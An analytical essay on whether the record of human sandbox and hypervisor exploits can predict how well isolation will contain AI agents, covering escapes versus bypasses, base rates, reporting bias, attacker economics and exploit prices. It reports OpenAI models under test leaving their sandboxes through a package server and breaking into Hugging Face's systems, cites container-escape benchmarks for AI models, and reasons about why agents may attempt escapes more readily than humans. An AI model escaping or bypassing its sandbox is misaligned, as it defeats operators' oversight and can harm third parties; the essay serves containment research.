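# Inferring AI containment reliability from the history of human exploits: selection bias and the choice of reference class

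## How is the human exploit record used to argue about containing AI?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer by writing code, running it, reading the output and continuing from there. Developers can't be sure in advance what that code will do, so they usually run agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code. Browser makers, cloud providers and malware analysts have used sandboxes since before AI agents existed, and human attackers have been trying to break out of them for about as long. Those attempts have produced a record of published flaws, documented intrusions, contest results and research papers. People who want to know how well a sandbox will contain an AI agent often start from this record.

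In arguments about containing AI, some people take the record of human exploits as evidence that good isolation almost never fails, while others take it as evidence that all isolation eventually fails. Whether either conclusion follows depends on how the record came about and on whether an AI agent is the same kind of attacker as the humans whose exploits it records.

### Barriers, escapes and bypasses

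The kernel is the core program of an operating system and controls memory, disks and network connections. Other programs reach the hardware by sending the kernel requests called system calls. An isolation boundary is a software or hardware barrier meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside its assigned environment. The machine that runs the sandbox is called the host, and the common kinds of boundary differ mostly in how much of the host's kernel the untrusted program can reach.

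A process sandbox provides the thinnest isolation, since the program runs directly on the host's kernel behind a filter that blocks some system calls. A container gives a group of programs its own view of files, processes and network, but it still shares the host's kernel, so a single flaw in that kernel can undo the isolation. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products for running AI-written code and counted roughly 3,500 published flaws in the Linux kernel over the 24 months to May 2026, against 11 in the five isolation programs themselves. Any of those kernel flaws that an ordinary program can trigger could also be a problem for a container.

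A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and the system inside it is called the guest. *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Hoffman, 2011), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the hypervisor as the component that controls the flow of instructions between guests and physical hardware. A program that takes over the guest's kernel has therefore taken over only the simulated computer. MicroVMs are stripped-down VMs with few simulated devices, and Amazon's Firecracker is a widely used program for running them. Google's gVisor, which is intermediate between containers and VMs, is a substitute kernel that handles most system calls itself and passes few on to the real one.

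In a public talk on July 1, 2026, the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj went through the same series of isolation methods and favoured microVMs, according to the technology news site The Stack. An agent with full control of its guest system would still have to defeat the virtualisation layer. Bhardwaj called that substantially harder than breaking out of a container, though he did not call it impossible.

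Scarfone and colleagues use "escape" for breaking out of a guest to reach the hypervisor, the host or other guests. A slightly tighter definition, which works for every kind of sandbox, is gaining control or code execution outside the boundary by defeating the boundary itself. A bypass means reaching the outside through an open, misconfigured or permitted path, with the boundary still intact. Bypasses are possible because working sandboxes are rarely sealed. Scarfone and colleagues point out that complete isolation would interfere with features people need, such as shared folders and clipboards.

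In practice, it is easy to confuse a bypass with an escape. About two weeks after Bhardwaj's talk, OpenAI models under test got out of their sandboxes and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, the models had exploited a zero-day (a flaw its maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed) in an internal server they were allowed to use for software packages. The Stack called this an escape, as most people would, but it was a bypass because OpenAI traced the way out to that server rather than to the VM. The incident counts as a containment failure, but including it in a tally of broken hypervisors would overstate how often hypervisors fail.

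### Base rates and how they go wrong

Suppose a courier wants to know whether a certain lock will protect an electric bicycle outside a railway station overnight. Last year the police logged 3 thefts of bicycles with this lock, and about 600 people in town use it, which gives a rate of about 0.5% a year. This is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a group of past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new case.

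The group of past cases is the reference class, and the courier could have picked a different one. Suppose 20 of the 600 owners left electric bicycles at the station overnight, and 2 of the 3 thefts were from them. The base rate in that class is 10%, twenty times the rate for all 600 owners, though both rates come from the same police log.

Both figures are also subject to selection bias, the error that arises when the cases observed differ systematically from the cases of interest. The log includes only the thefts that owners report, and owners of cheap bicycles often don't bother. Thieves may also have passed over many locked bicycles because unlocked ones stood beside them, in which case the low figure reflects the neighbours' carelessness more than the quality of the lock. Keeping the same log for another ten years would not correct the bias.

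### The optimistic argument

People seldom write the optimistic argument out in full. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Skilled people have attacked these boundaries for years.
2. Few escapes are publicly known.
3. The known escapes reflect what attackers can do.
4. An AI agent resembles those attackers.

It follows from these premises that isolation will probably contain an AI agent. BoxLite, which makes microVM software for agents, argues this briefly in its documentation, saying that VM escapes are "extremely rare" and that cloud providers whose business depends on VM isolation have hardened the code. Specialists shared this confidence. Dinaburg (2026) recalls in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that the answer to whether an agent could get out of a VM was for a long time "no, absolutely not".

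The first premise is broadly true but doesn't apply equally to every product, because "these boundaries" covers products that have drawn very different amounts of attention. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list Firecracker as 8.6 years old with about 34,200 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, a crude measure of how many developers have noticed a project. Libkrun, another program for running microVMs, is 5.7 years old and has about 2,100 stars. The years people have spent attacking Firecracker can't be counted as time spent attacking libkrun.

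The second premise holds up as a statement about counts. Andronchik and Lokhmakov class seven of the 11 flaws in their two-year window as relevant to escape, which is not many for five widely different programs. These were all four of the flaws in runc, a program that starts and runs containers, two in Firecracker and one in Cloud Hypervisor, which also runs microVMs. The three in gVisor were of other kinds, and libkrun had no published flaws.

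The argument then depends on the third premise, which infers what attackers can do from what became public. This inference fails if capable attackers rarely try, or if they succeed and keep quiet about it.

The fourth is shaky for at least one reason that doesn't depend on speculation about machine intelligence. Most human attackers must break into a system before they can try to escape a sandbox. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, observe that an agent can run code inside the container from the start because its operators allow it to. At best, an agent resembles only those attackers who had already gained that access.

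BoxLite also gives a reason that does not depend on the exploit record. A hypervisor has much less code than a full kernel and gives an attacker fewer points of contact. This is a decent argument, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out that a small attack surface limits only how much code an attacker can reach, not the rate of bugs in that code.

### The pessimistic argument

The opposite argument is that containment will fail, because people have broken every major boundary at least once and a capable AI system will be able to do what people have done.

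Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) made an early and much more careful argument of this kind in *The AGI Containment Problem*, a paper on how to test artificial general intelligence safely. They searched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, the public catalogue of disclosed software flaws. They concluded that operating-system sandboxes were "not yet airtight" and that researchers were still finding flaws in leading virtual machine (VM) software that let code in a guest reach the host. They inferred that no single mechanism suffices, not that containment was hopeless, and recommended stacking several so that an attacker who defeats one layer still faces the next.

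The stronger version, "every major boundary has been broken", is true of some products only if a flaw that might permit an escape counts the same as an escape that someone carried out. It fits runc easily, since Andronchik and Lokhmakov class 13 of its 16 historical flaws as escapes. For gVisor they find only one such flaw, from 2018. They dropped their working assumption that Firecracker had no published hypervisor escape because of two advisories in 2026. But neither advisory included a demonstration of full control over the host, and an attacker would need considerable further work to gain that control from one of the two flaws.

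Even if the premise is true, it shows only that at least one attack has succeeded. Makers fix the flaws they learn of, and a machine with the fix installed is no longer open to that attack. Many machines lack the fix, and a known flaw is one that has been disclosed or fixed upstream but is still present on a given machine. A list of past successes, however long, doesn't show how likely the next determined attempt is to succeed against an up-to-date boundary.

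Both arguments rely on the same published cases, and publication distorts each argument differently. The optimist's evidence leaves out successful exploits that nobody disclosed, while the pessimist's leaves out failed attempts, since an attacker who spends three months on a hypervisor and gets nowhere has little to publish.

### What one entry in each record stands for

A base rate needs a numerator (how often the thing happened) and a denominator (how often it could have). The public exploit records were built mostly to help people patch their machines, not to measure base rates, and what they count varies a good deal.

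| Record | One entry | Usable as numerator for | Usable as denominator for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability databases | One disclosed flaw | Flaws disclosed per product per year | The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit |
| Lists of flaws exploited in the wild | One flaw that attackers used or, on some lists, tried to use | The same share; exploited flaws detected per year | The share of exploited flaws that concern isolation |
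| Contests | One attempt on a named target | Successes on stage | Attempts by contestants who came prepared |
| Bounty programmes | One accepted report | Flaws bought at a given price | Little, since people who find nothing file nothing |
| Academic exploit collections | One trial against a chosen weakness | Successful trials | All trials, given that the weakness is there |

A CVE entry records a flaw, which may never have been exploited or even shown to be exploitable. The number of entries also depends on how hard people look for flaws, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that a higher count is compatible with more security work rather than less. Counts also change as the database receives late filings. When they repeated their tally after six weeks, a sample of kernel flaws dating from May 2025 had grown from 28 to 86 for this reason.

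Lists of exploited flaws reflect real attacks more closely. A prominent one is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, after CISA added 245 that year, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries*. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation by real attackers, and a clear remedy.

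Because of the second condition, the list is a poor count of successes for anyone trying to estimate an escape rate. "Exploitation" includes failed attempts, even those on a decoy machine or on one that never had the flaw, but excludes security research and proof-of-concept code. A researcher who repeatedly escapes from a hypervisor in the laboratory therefore adds nothing to the list, even though a criminal's failed attack can add an entry. This is sensible for a list meant to tell federal agencies what to patch first, under rules that CISA (2026) revised in June 2026.

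Google's threat intelligence group keeps a narrower tally of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was public. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, report 90 for 2025, after 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They note that the figures cover only detected and disclosed cases. Counting individual flaws is a problem here too, because attackers often need several in a row to reach one goal. Mobile zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, and they attribute part of the rise to some attacks using three or more flaws and to researchers getting better at recovering whole sequences.

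VM escapes have the same problem. On March 4, 2025, Broadcom, the owner of VMware, fixed three flaws in its ESX hypervisor products that attackers could combine to escape a VM, and said it had information that exploitation had occurred in real attacks. Security Affairs, a security news site, reported the flaws as three zero-days. The same case can be counted as three flaws or one method of escape, but neither count shows how many times attackers escaped.

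A contest organiser names targets, offers prizes and publishes the day's results, so the total number of attempts is known, although contestants choose which targets to attack and do most of their work beforehand. A bounty programme pays for reports of flaws, so its records omit people who looked and found nothing.

Academic collections give the cleanest fractions. Marchand and colleagues built SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container tasks, each with a weakness that has a known working exploit. They told AI models to escape and counted a success only when the model retrieved a particular string from the host's files. In the main experiment, every model had five tries per task and a fixed budget. This is a directed test, meaning a trial in which a named attacker is told to escape a named configuration and the effort spent is recorded. It measures the success rate given that the weakness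 is present, and on a well-maintained machine, meeting that condition may be the main difficulty. Some of the 18 tasks rely on misconfiguration, so by the definitions above they measure bypass, not escape.

Other academic collections measure different things under similar names. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of this literature, puts SandboxEscapeBench in the same category as RedCode, which has more than 4,000 test cases measuring whether a model will run or write code already known to be risky. A high score on one of these benchmarks doesn't imply a high or low score on the other.

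The number of times Firecracker runs is also a poor denominator for estimating the risk of escape. The technology site Noqta reports that Firecracker underpins more than 15 trillion runs a month of Amazon's Lambda service, and dividing a handful of published flaws by that number makes the risk look close to zero. But those runs are overwhelmingly customers' ordinary programs, which do things like resize images and answer web requests. These programs don't try to get out, so running them doesn't test whether a program could.

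### Attempts, successes and reports

What the records leave out becomes clearer with a simple identity:

**known escapes per year = attempts × success rate × reporting rate**

The attempt rate is how often attackers try to escape. The success rate is the share of attempts that work, and the reporting rate is the share of successes that become publicly known. Multiplying the three gives, by definition, the rate of publicly known escapes, as long as they all refer to the same boundary, the same attackers and the same year.

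Suppose a boundary has 2 known escapes a year. Attackers might have made 1,000 attempts, of which 1% succeeded, with 20% of the successes becoming known (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2). The record would be the same if they had made only 10 attempts, half had succeeded, and 40% of the successes had become known (10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2). The number of known escapes therefore can't show whether an attempt has a 1% or a 50% chance of success.

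How much the gap matters to someone about to run an agent depends on how often the agent tries. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.99²⁰, about 18%, in the first world and practically 100% in the second. Real attempts by one agent on one machine are not independent, since an agent that lacks the necessary idea on one attempt may also lack it on the next. Still, repeated attempts can be cheap, as many of the runs in the experiments of Marchand and colleagues cost around a dollar each.

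By the identity, the success rate equals known escapes divided by the product of attempts and reporting rate. The count of known escapes is not enough to calculate it, because the number of attempts and the reporting rate are both unknown. Knowing the number of attempts would at least give a minimum success rate, because the reporting rate cannot exceed 1. Two known escapes in 1,000 attempts would mean a success rate of at least 0.2%, and two in 10 would mean at least 20%. Without the number of attempts, the count does not give a useful minimum either.

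The pessimist's premise is no stronger under the same analysis. Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts on a boundary over its lifetime, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is ten, so the boundary would count as "broken" by any standard even though it stops nearly every attempt.

Even a correct success rate is an average over whoever happened to try. The 1% in the first world could come from 1,000 attackers with a 1% chance each, or from 990 who had no chance and 10 who never fail. If an operator's agent resembles those 10, the average would greatly understate the risk.

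Libkrun has no published flaws, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov give three possible explanations: there are none, nobody has looked, or people found some and fixed them without asking for a CVE number. For escapes instead of flaws, these roughly correspond to a success rate of zero, an attempt rate of zero and a reporting rate of zero. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the second explanation is the most likely, because they found no sign that libkrun's developers run automated bug-hunting tools on it, and they leave libkrun unranked for published flaws instead of placing it first.

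The falling share of browser exploits is open to more than one interpretation, as a count of zero is. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in Google's 2025 tally, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser hardening works, but add that attackers have become better at hiding, which may have reduced the number of cases observed. Hardening lowers the success rate of attacks, while better hiding lowers the rate at which successful attacks are reported. Attackers may also be making fewer attempts on browsers because other targets are easier, but a tally of detected exploits doesn't include attempts.

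## Are escapes rare because isolation is strong or because attackers have cheaper options?

How often attackers try to escape depends partly on what else they could do with the same time and money. An attacker who wants money will try an escape only if its expected gain is positive and higher than that of the best alternative. Escapes that fail either condition aren't tried, so they are missing from the record even if they would have worked.

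### A worked example

Suppose a criminal wants a company's customer data, which is worth $100,000 and stored in a VM at a cloud provider. The criminal could buy an employee's stolen login credentials for $5,000. These work half the time, so the expected gain is 0.5 × $100,000 − $5,000 = $45,000. The criminal could instead rent a VM on the same host and escape from it. An exploit for this costs $200,000 and works 90% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.9 × $100,000 − $200,000 = −$110,000.

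Suppose nine in ten attempts to escape a particular hypervisor would succeed, but every criminal in a position to try buys credentials instead. After ten years, the record contains no escapes from that hypervisor because nobody has attempted one.

If the exploit gets cheaper, the record stays empty for a while and then changes abruptly:

| Price of the exploit | Expected gain from escaping | Expected gain from credentials | Choice |
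|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | −$110,000 | $45,000 | Credentials |
| $60,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | Credentials |
| $40,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 | Escape |

When the exploit costs $60,000, an escape would make money, but credentials still make more. At $40,000, every criminal in this position switches to escapes. An attacker who has the exploit has the same 90% chance of escaping in every row, but someone who had only the record to go on would see years without escapes, then a run of them, and might conclude that the hypervisor had suddenly got worse.

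If the exploit in this example costs $200,000 because flaws in the hypervisor are hard to find, then the isolation is strong in the sense that breaking it takes a lot of work. It is still weak against anyone who has the exploit, which nearly always succeeds. The two explanations for the rarity of escapes are therefore compatible, because isolation can be strong enough to make thieves look elsewhere and still fail to stop an attacker who has no other option.

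### Evidence that attackers avoid work

Real attackers seem to leave many workable attacks unused. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why most internet users come to no harm in a given year despite their careless habits. They argue that a large-scale attacker has to make a profit on average, and many attacks that would work on a particular victim lose money when tried on everyone. For example, knowing the name of a customer's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth.

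In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley examines attackers' gains and costs in more detail. The average gain has to cover failed attacks as well as successful ones, and the costs include finding suitable victims and turning access into money, neither of which is easy. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million. Finding victims would be particularly hard for someone escaping from a rented cloud VM, who usually can't choose, or even see, whose machines share the host. The worked example made this step unrealistically easy for the criminal.

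Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) tested the idea quantitatively in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*. The attacker in their model already has a working exploit, which earns less as owners patch their machines. A new exploit costs a lot up front, while keeping the old one going costs almost nothing. The attacker does best to wait until income from the old exploit has fallen far enough to justify the expense of a new one. Such an attacker would rarely build a second exploit for a software version that the first one already breaks, and would favour flaws that are easy to exploit.

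They tested these predictions on about 2.3 million records from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers monitored for up to three years. Each record described a pair of successive attacks, so the test could show whether attackers had moved on to a new flaw. Attackers mostly hadn't, and repeated attacks through the same flaw were the most common kind in every category of software. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. The clearest exception was a pair of exploits for the same version of Internet Explorer. The second was largely a rearranged copy of the first, so making it would have taken almost no effort.

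This is good evidence about the direction of the effect, but the regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked, and results for server software were mixed. Allodi and colleagues also consider another explanation, that a few skilled people write all the exploits and lack the time to write more. They think the competitive underground market makes this unlikely, though they could not observe exploit writers at work. If they are wrong, attackers lack expertise rather than willingness to put in effort, and an AI system that supplied the expertise would still change their behaviour.

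A more serious limitation here is that the data cover mass attackers, who generally work remotely and start without access to the machines they attack. An escape starts from inside a guest. Attackers who rarely get that far, and who can make a living without doing so, will add very few escape attempts to the record.

Current figures also suggest that attackers use only a small share of the flaws available to them. By mid-November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed steady, and VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones during the year. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026)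 reports a similar share, about 1%, for flaws that researchers found with AI.

The 1.4% of recorded flaws known to have been exploited supports the claim that attackers are selective, but it can't be turned into a probability that an attack on a given flaw would fail. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of recorded and exploited flaws, does not divide one count by the other, because the number of recorded flaws has grown partly through more organisations gaining the right to file them. More filing lowers the share even if attackers' behaviour stays the same. Attackers also didn't turn down an opportunity in every one of the other 98.6%, because some of those flaws are useless to them and they may have exploited others without anyone noticing.

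Attackers' choice of targets is also informative. Of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck first saw exploited in 2025, 191 were in firewalls, VPN gateways and similar devices at the edge of a network, and 163 were in systems for managing websites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). Attackers can often reach these products directly from the internet, but a hypervisor escape flaw is useless to them until they control a guest.

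Ransomware groups have a strong reason to want control of a hypervisor, since one host may run dozens of a victim's servers and they can encrypt them all at once. They usually get it by logging in to the hypervisor's management software with an administrator's stolen credentials. This bypasses the boundary between guest and host without testing it, so the attack isn't counted as an escape even if the company loses every VM.

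However, attackers are getting faster. Clubic reports that VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. In the work-averse model, attackers adopt new exploits sooner when these cost less to develop, so the drop is consistent with falling development costs. Better detection could also account for some of it.

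### Price as a measure of strength

If attackers respond to cost, it makes sense to try to measure that cost directly instead of counting attacks. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed rating a system by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. By this measure, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 would be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief.

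Schechter also explained how a market could measure the cost of breaking a product. A company that buys a working exploit for a rival's product shows that breaking it costs no more than the exploit's price, since a criminal could have bought the same exploit. To get a lower bound for its own product, the company offers a reward for every flaw and fixes each one reported until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward. The method needs no record of attacks, which makes it attractive for boundaries that few people attack.

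Exploit brokers, who buy exploits from researchers and resell them, have advertised prices for VM escapes. One broker, Zerodium, offered up to $80,000 for a VMware ESXi escape in August 2017 and up to $500,000 in March 2019 (Paganini, 2019, *Zerodium $500,000 for VMware ESXi, Microsoft Hyper-V Exploits*). SecurityWeek reported that the exploit had to work reliably on a default configuration and give full access to the host.

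These prices do not reliably measure the cost of breaking ESXi. They would imply that it became about six times as strong in 19 months, and the last increase, from $200,000 to $500,000, came in a single announcement. Zerodium's chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, told ZDNet that the new rate would last a couple of months, after which the company would keep or reduce it depending on how many exploits it had bought. The company was using the price to manage its stock of exploits. An advertised price alone also establishes neither of Schechter's bounds, because the upper bound requires an actual purchase and the lower bound requires that sellers stop coming forward.

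The 2019 prices are too old to apply to current hypervisors, and newer figures are hard to interpret. Crowdfense, another broker, advertised $10,000 to $9 million for exclusive exploits across many kinds of product, according to Security Affairs. DragonSlayer101's *Hackers are selling a critical Windows zero-day exploit for $220,000* describes a criminal advertisement for an exploit that gives full control of a Windows machine, but doesn't establish that anyone paid the asking price. Bounties for escapes from KVM, the virtualisation software built into Linux, have ranged from $50,000 to $250,000. One engineer quoted in Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) claimed, without evidence, that the escape with the $50,000 bounty would sell for $1 million underground.

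The price of an exploit depends on demand as well as on the work of producing it. If most customers can get what they want with stolen credentials, they won't bid much for a VM escape, even one that took a year to develop. Strong demand can make an easy exploit expensive for a while. Exclusivity also raises the price, because a buyer like Crowdfense is paying partly for the seller not to tell the software's maker. A researcher who would rather see the flaw fixed may accept much less.

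Resale and repeated use weaken the link further. A footnote to Schechter's $1,000 example says it assumes that the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. The worked example changes in the same way if the attacker can reuse the exploit. With three victims, the escape route makes a profit of 3 × $90,000 − $200,000 = $70,000. With five, it earns $250,000, compared with $225,000 from buying credentials for the same five. A provider therefore can't assume it is safe because an exploit costs $200,000 and each customer stores only $100,000 worth of data.

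Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what an exploit is worth to a thief who uses it on one victim after another. Each use carries some chance of exposing the flaw, after which the maker fixes it and the thefts end. With an unlimited supply of equally attractive victims, the result is

**value of the exploit = (expected takings per theft − expected punishment) ÷ chance that each use exposes it**

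If we ignore punishment, the escape in the worked example yields an average of $90,000 per theft. If each use has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw, the thief can expect ten thefts, so the exploit is worth $900,000. If the chance is 50%, the thief can expect only two, so the exploit is worth $180,000, which is less than it costs. Attempts on this boundary would therefore stop if defenders got better at noticing them, even if the boundary itself were no stronger.

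At least one group of attackers thought it worthwhile to build a tool for escaping VMs. According to *VMware ESXi zero-day exploits* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, researchers at the security firm Huntress found a toolkit in December 2025 that exploited three VMware flaws Broadcom had fixed in March 2025. Timestamps in the toolkit went back to February 2024, so its developers may have been able to use it for a year or more before the fix. The tool was still useful after the fix, since Mishcon de Reya reports that over 30,000 ESXi instances remained at risk in January 2026.

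Exploit prices are still some evidence of how strong a boundary is. If an exploit that breaks a boundary has actually sold for $50,000, that is good reason to doubt the boundary could protect secrets worth millions of dollars. High advertised prices are much weaker evidence that a boundary is strong, because they don't show how many customers share the expense or how often each customer uses the exploit.

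### States and spies

One reply is that all this applies only to thieves. Intelligence services don't have to make a profit, and they want things worth far more than $100,000. If even they rarely escape from VMs, the argument goes, isolation must be strong.

This is partly right. Suppose an intelligence service values the data in the worked example at $10 million. The expected gain is then about $5 million from the stolen credentials and $8.8 million from the escape, so the service prefers the escape. When the data is valuable enough, reliability matters more than the price of the exploit. Allodi and colleagues likewise exclude targeted attackers from their model because such groups have the resources to study a particular victim and find zero-days to use against it.

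But a service also has to consider what it loses if the target discovers the exploit. If there is a 50% chance of discovery with each use, and the service expects the exploit to be worth another $10 million against later targets, the expected loss is $5 million. The net gain from escaping falls to $3.8 million, and credentials are the better choice again. The service could also try the credentials first and use the exploit only if they fail, as long as the failure doesn't alert the target. Either way, it attempts fewer escapes than we would expect from its wealth.

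Even an intelligence service with no profit motive has a limited budget. The people who can find flaws in hypervisors can also find them in phones and firewalls, so assigning them to one leaves less time for the others. The service chooses based on where its targets keep their secrets and how else it could get them, so a lack of hypervisor escapes could reflect a good supply of phone exploits.

The reply shows that attackers probably make some attempts to escape when the boundary protects very valuable data, but it doesn't show that few attempts succeed, because intelligence services that escape have good reason to keep it secret.

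### Which thresholds an AI agent may lack

Much of what keeps human attackers from trying to escape may not restrain an AI agent. The first difference is that an agent doesn't need to recover the cost of an escape, because its operator pays for the computing. That cost may also be low, as it was in many of the container tests by Marchand and colleagues, though finding a new flaw in a hypervisor would take much more work.

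In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley points out that if an attack costs nothing, his profit condition rules out no attacks, so the defender can't safely neglect any weakness. Similarly, Allodi and colleagues show that the "all-powerful" attacker of traditional security analysis is a special case of their economic model, in which the cost of developing an exploit goes to zero. No agent's costs have reached zero, but conclusions drawn from human restraint get weaker as costs approach it.

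An agent may also lack easier alternatives. Unlike the criminal in the worked example, an agent in a well-configured sandbox can't buy a password or rob a different company. If an open path exists, an agent may well prefer it, as the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face did when they went out through a package server. But as operators close these paths, any remaining attempts will have to target the boundary itself. Human attackers are seldom in that position because they always have the rest of the internet available to them.

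An AI agent may also have no fear of wasting a valuable exploit. A human attacker who reveals a flaw risks prosecution and can't count on using the flaw again, but an agent whose memory ends with its current task has no future use to protect. It might still hold back because of its training, or because it expects its operator to notice and shut it down. An agent that keeps notes between tasks could also have some reason to save an exploit.

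An agent also needs a reason to leave the sandbox, and most tasks don't provide one. An agent that formats spreadsheets, for example, gains nothing by reaching the host. Agents could attempt escape less often than human attackers or much more often, depending on what operators ask them to do and how developers have trained them. Operators can't estimate that rate from the human record, because the prices of passwords and exploits influenced how often people attempted escapes.

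The two kinds of attacker overlap, because people can use AI agents to find flaws. Schechter defined the cost to break as the lowest cost for *anyone*, so it falls as soon as one attacker can do the work more cheaply. If an agent could develop the $200,000 exploit in the worked example for $40,000 of computing, human criminals would start escaping too.

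## How many escapes go unreported?

An escape enters the public record only if someone detects it, works out what the attacker did and publishes the result. The reporting rate is the product of these three probabilities, so it can be low even if none of them is. If defenders detect half of all escapes, correctly explain half of those and publish half of the explained cases, the public learns of 12.5% of escapes (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Nobody seems to have measured these probabilities for sandbox escapes, so most of the evidence concerns software flaws and attacks in general.

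### Where escapes drop out of the record

The chance of detecting an attack depends partly on the product. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in 2025 that affected devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and firewalls, and think the true number was higher. Most of these devices lack the software that companies use to spot intrusions on ordinary computers. All 90 flaws in the 2025 tally have fixes, so the tally would not include a flaw that attackers are still exploiting in secret.

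How many exploits go unreported also depends on what the attackers want. Extortionists have to tell their victims about a theft to get paid. In late September 2025, criminals claiming a connection to the extortion brand CL0P emailed executives at many organisations and said they had stolen data from their Oracle business software. Charrier and colleagues found that exploitation of the software had begun as early as August 9. Spies who had stolen the same data would have had no reason to send the emails, and the flaw might have stayed secret for much longer.

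Investigators can also find an intrusion without being able to explain it fully. In May 2025, the Belgian security firm NVISO was responding to a break-in when it found that the attackers had exploited an unknown flaw in VMware software, The Stack reported. The exploitation had begun in mid-October 2024, according to NVISO's *You name it, VMware elevates it (CVE-2025-41244)* (2025). The flaw gave an ordinary user full control within a VM, so this was not an escape. NVISO was confident that a particular hacking group had triggered the flaw, but could not tell whether the group had done so deliberately or by accident. A less thorough investigation could easily have recorded the break-in and missed the flaw.

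Even when an attack is well understood, the vendor may not mention it when releasing the fix. SecurityWeek's *Broadcom Fails to Disclose Zero-Day Exploitation of VMware Vulnerability* reports that Broadcom fixed this flaw on September 29, 2025, but left the exploitation out of its advisory, although it usually warns customers about attacks it has detected. The public learned of the attacks because an outside firm had found them and chose to publish. If a cloud provider caught a customer escaping from a VM, there might be no outside firm to report it, and the provider would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

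Developers sometimes fix a flaw before anyone has identified it as a security flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports that people connected with Cisco, Apple and several open-source projects suggested that fixes by a company's own staff may go unrecorded. If an attacker had been using such a flaw to escape, neither the flaw nor the escapes would appear in the usual records.

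### How long flaws stay secret

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines an anonymous research group's exploits, which the group had tried to keep secret. Some members of the group, which the study calls BUSBY, had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, excluding another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. Analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each underlying flaw, searching databases, mailing lists and other public sources for any sign that outsiders knew of it.

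By March 2016, 83 of the 207 flaws were public, including eight that BUSBY had disclosed itself. Another 79 were still secret, and the analysts could not determine the status of 24. Developers had removed the remaining 21 while revising their code, apparently without anyone noticing the security flaws. People had also discussed six of the 83 public flaws openly as ordinary bugs, without anyone issuing a security warning.

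Official descriptions could also be misleading. The CVE entry for one flaw described it as a way to crash a program, but BUSBY had used it to gain extra privileges, which is usually more serious. Anyone counting escape flaws will miss one that a database describes as a mere crash. The collection also included a flaw that allowed a sandbox escape in a Microsoft product. Another product contained the same code, where the flaw was still secret after Microsoft's version was fixed.

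Ablon and Bogart estimated how long exploits stay secret using survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that counts each exploit still secret at the end of the study as having lasted at least until then. Averaging only the exploits that had become public would have left out those that had lasted longest. For the 127 exploits with suitable data, the median lifetime was 5.07 years. A quarter became public within about 1.5 years, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84, but calculating it required an assumption about how long the remaining exploits would stay secret after the study ended.

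They also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.8% of a stock of secret flaws in a year, 0.87% in 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. A constant rate of 5.8% a year would imply an average lifetime of about 17 years, which is longer than the average they reported. However, the yearly rate is a median over intervals that varied widely. The survival analysis also left out flaws in abandoned products and flaws that vanished in code revisions, which shortens the average lifetime.

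A flaw can stay secret for years because nobody uses it, so these lifetimes aren't direct evidence of hidden attacks. One team of exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its exploits never went to customers, while another said that 99% did. None of the developers they interviewed believed that a customer's attack had ever exposed one of their exploits. Most exploits stopped working because the code changed. If the developers are right, each use by this sort of customer has a very small chance of exposing the flaw. That chance is central to Schechter and Smith's formula. However, the developers may be wrong, because they seldom learn what customers do with their exploits.

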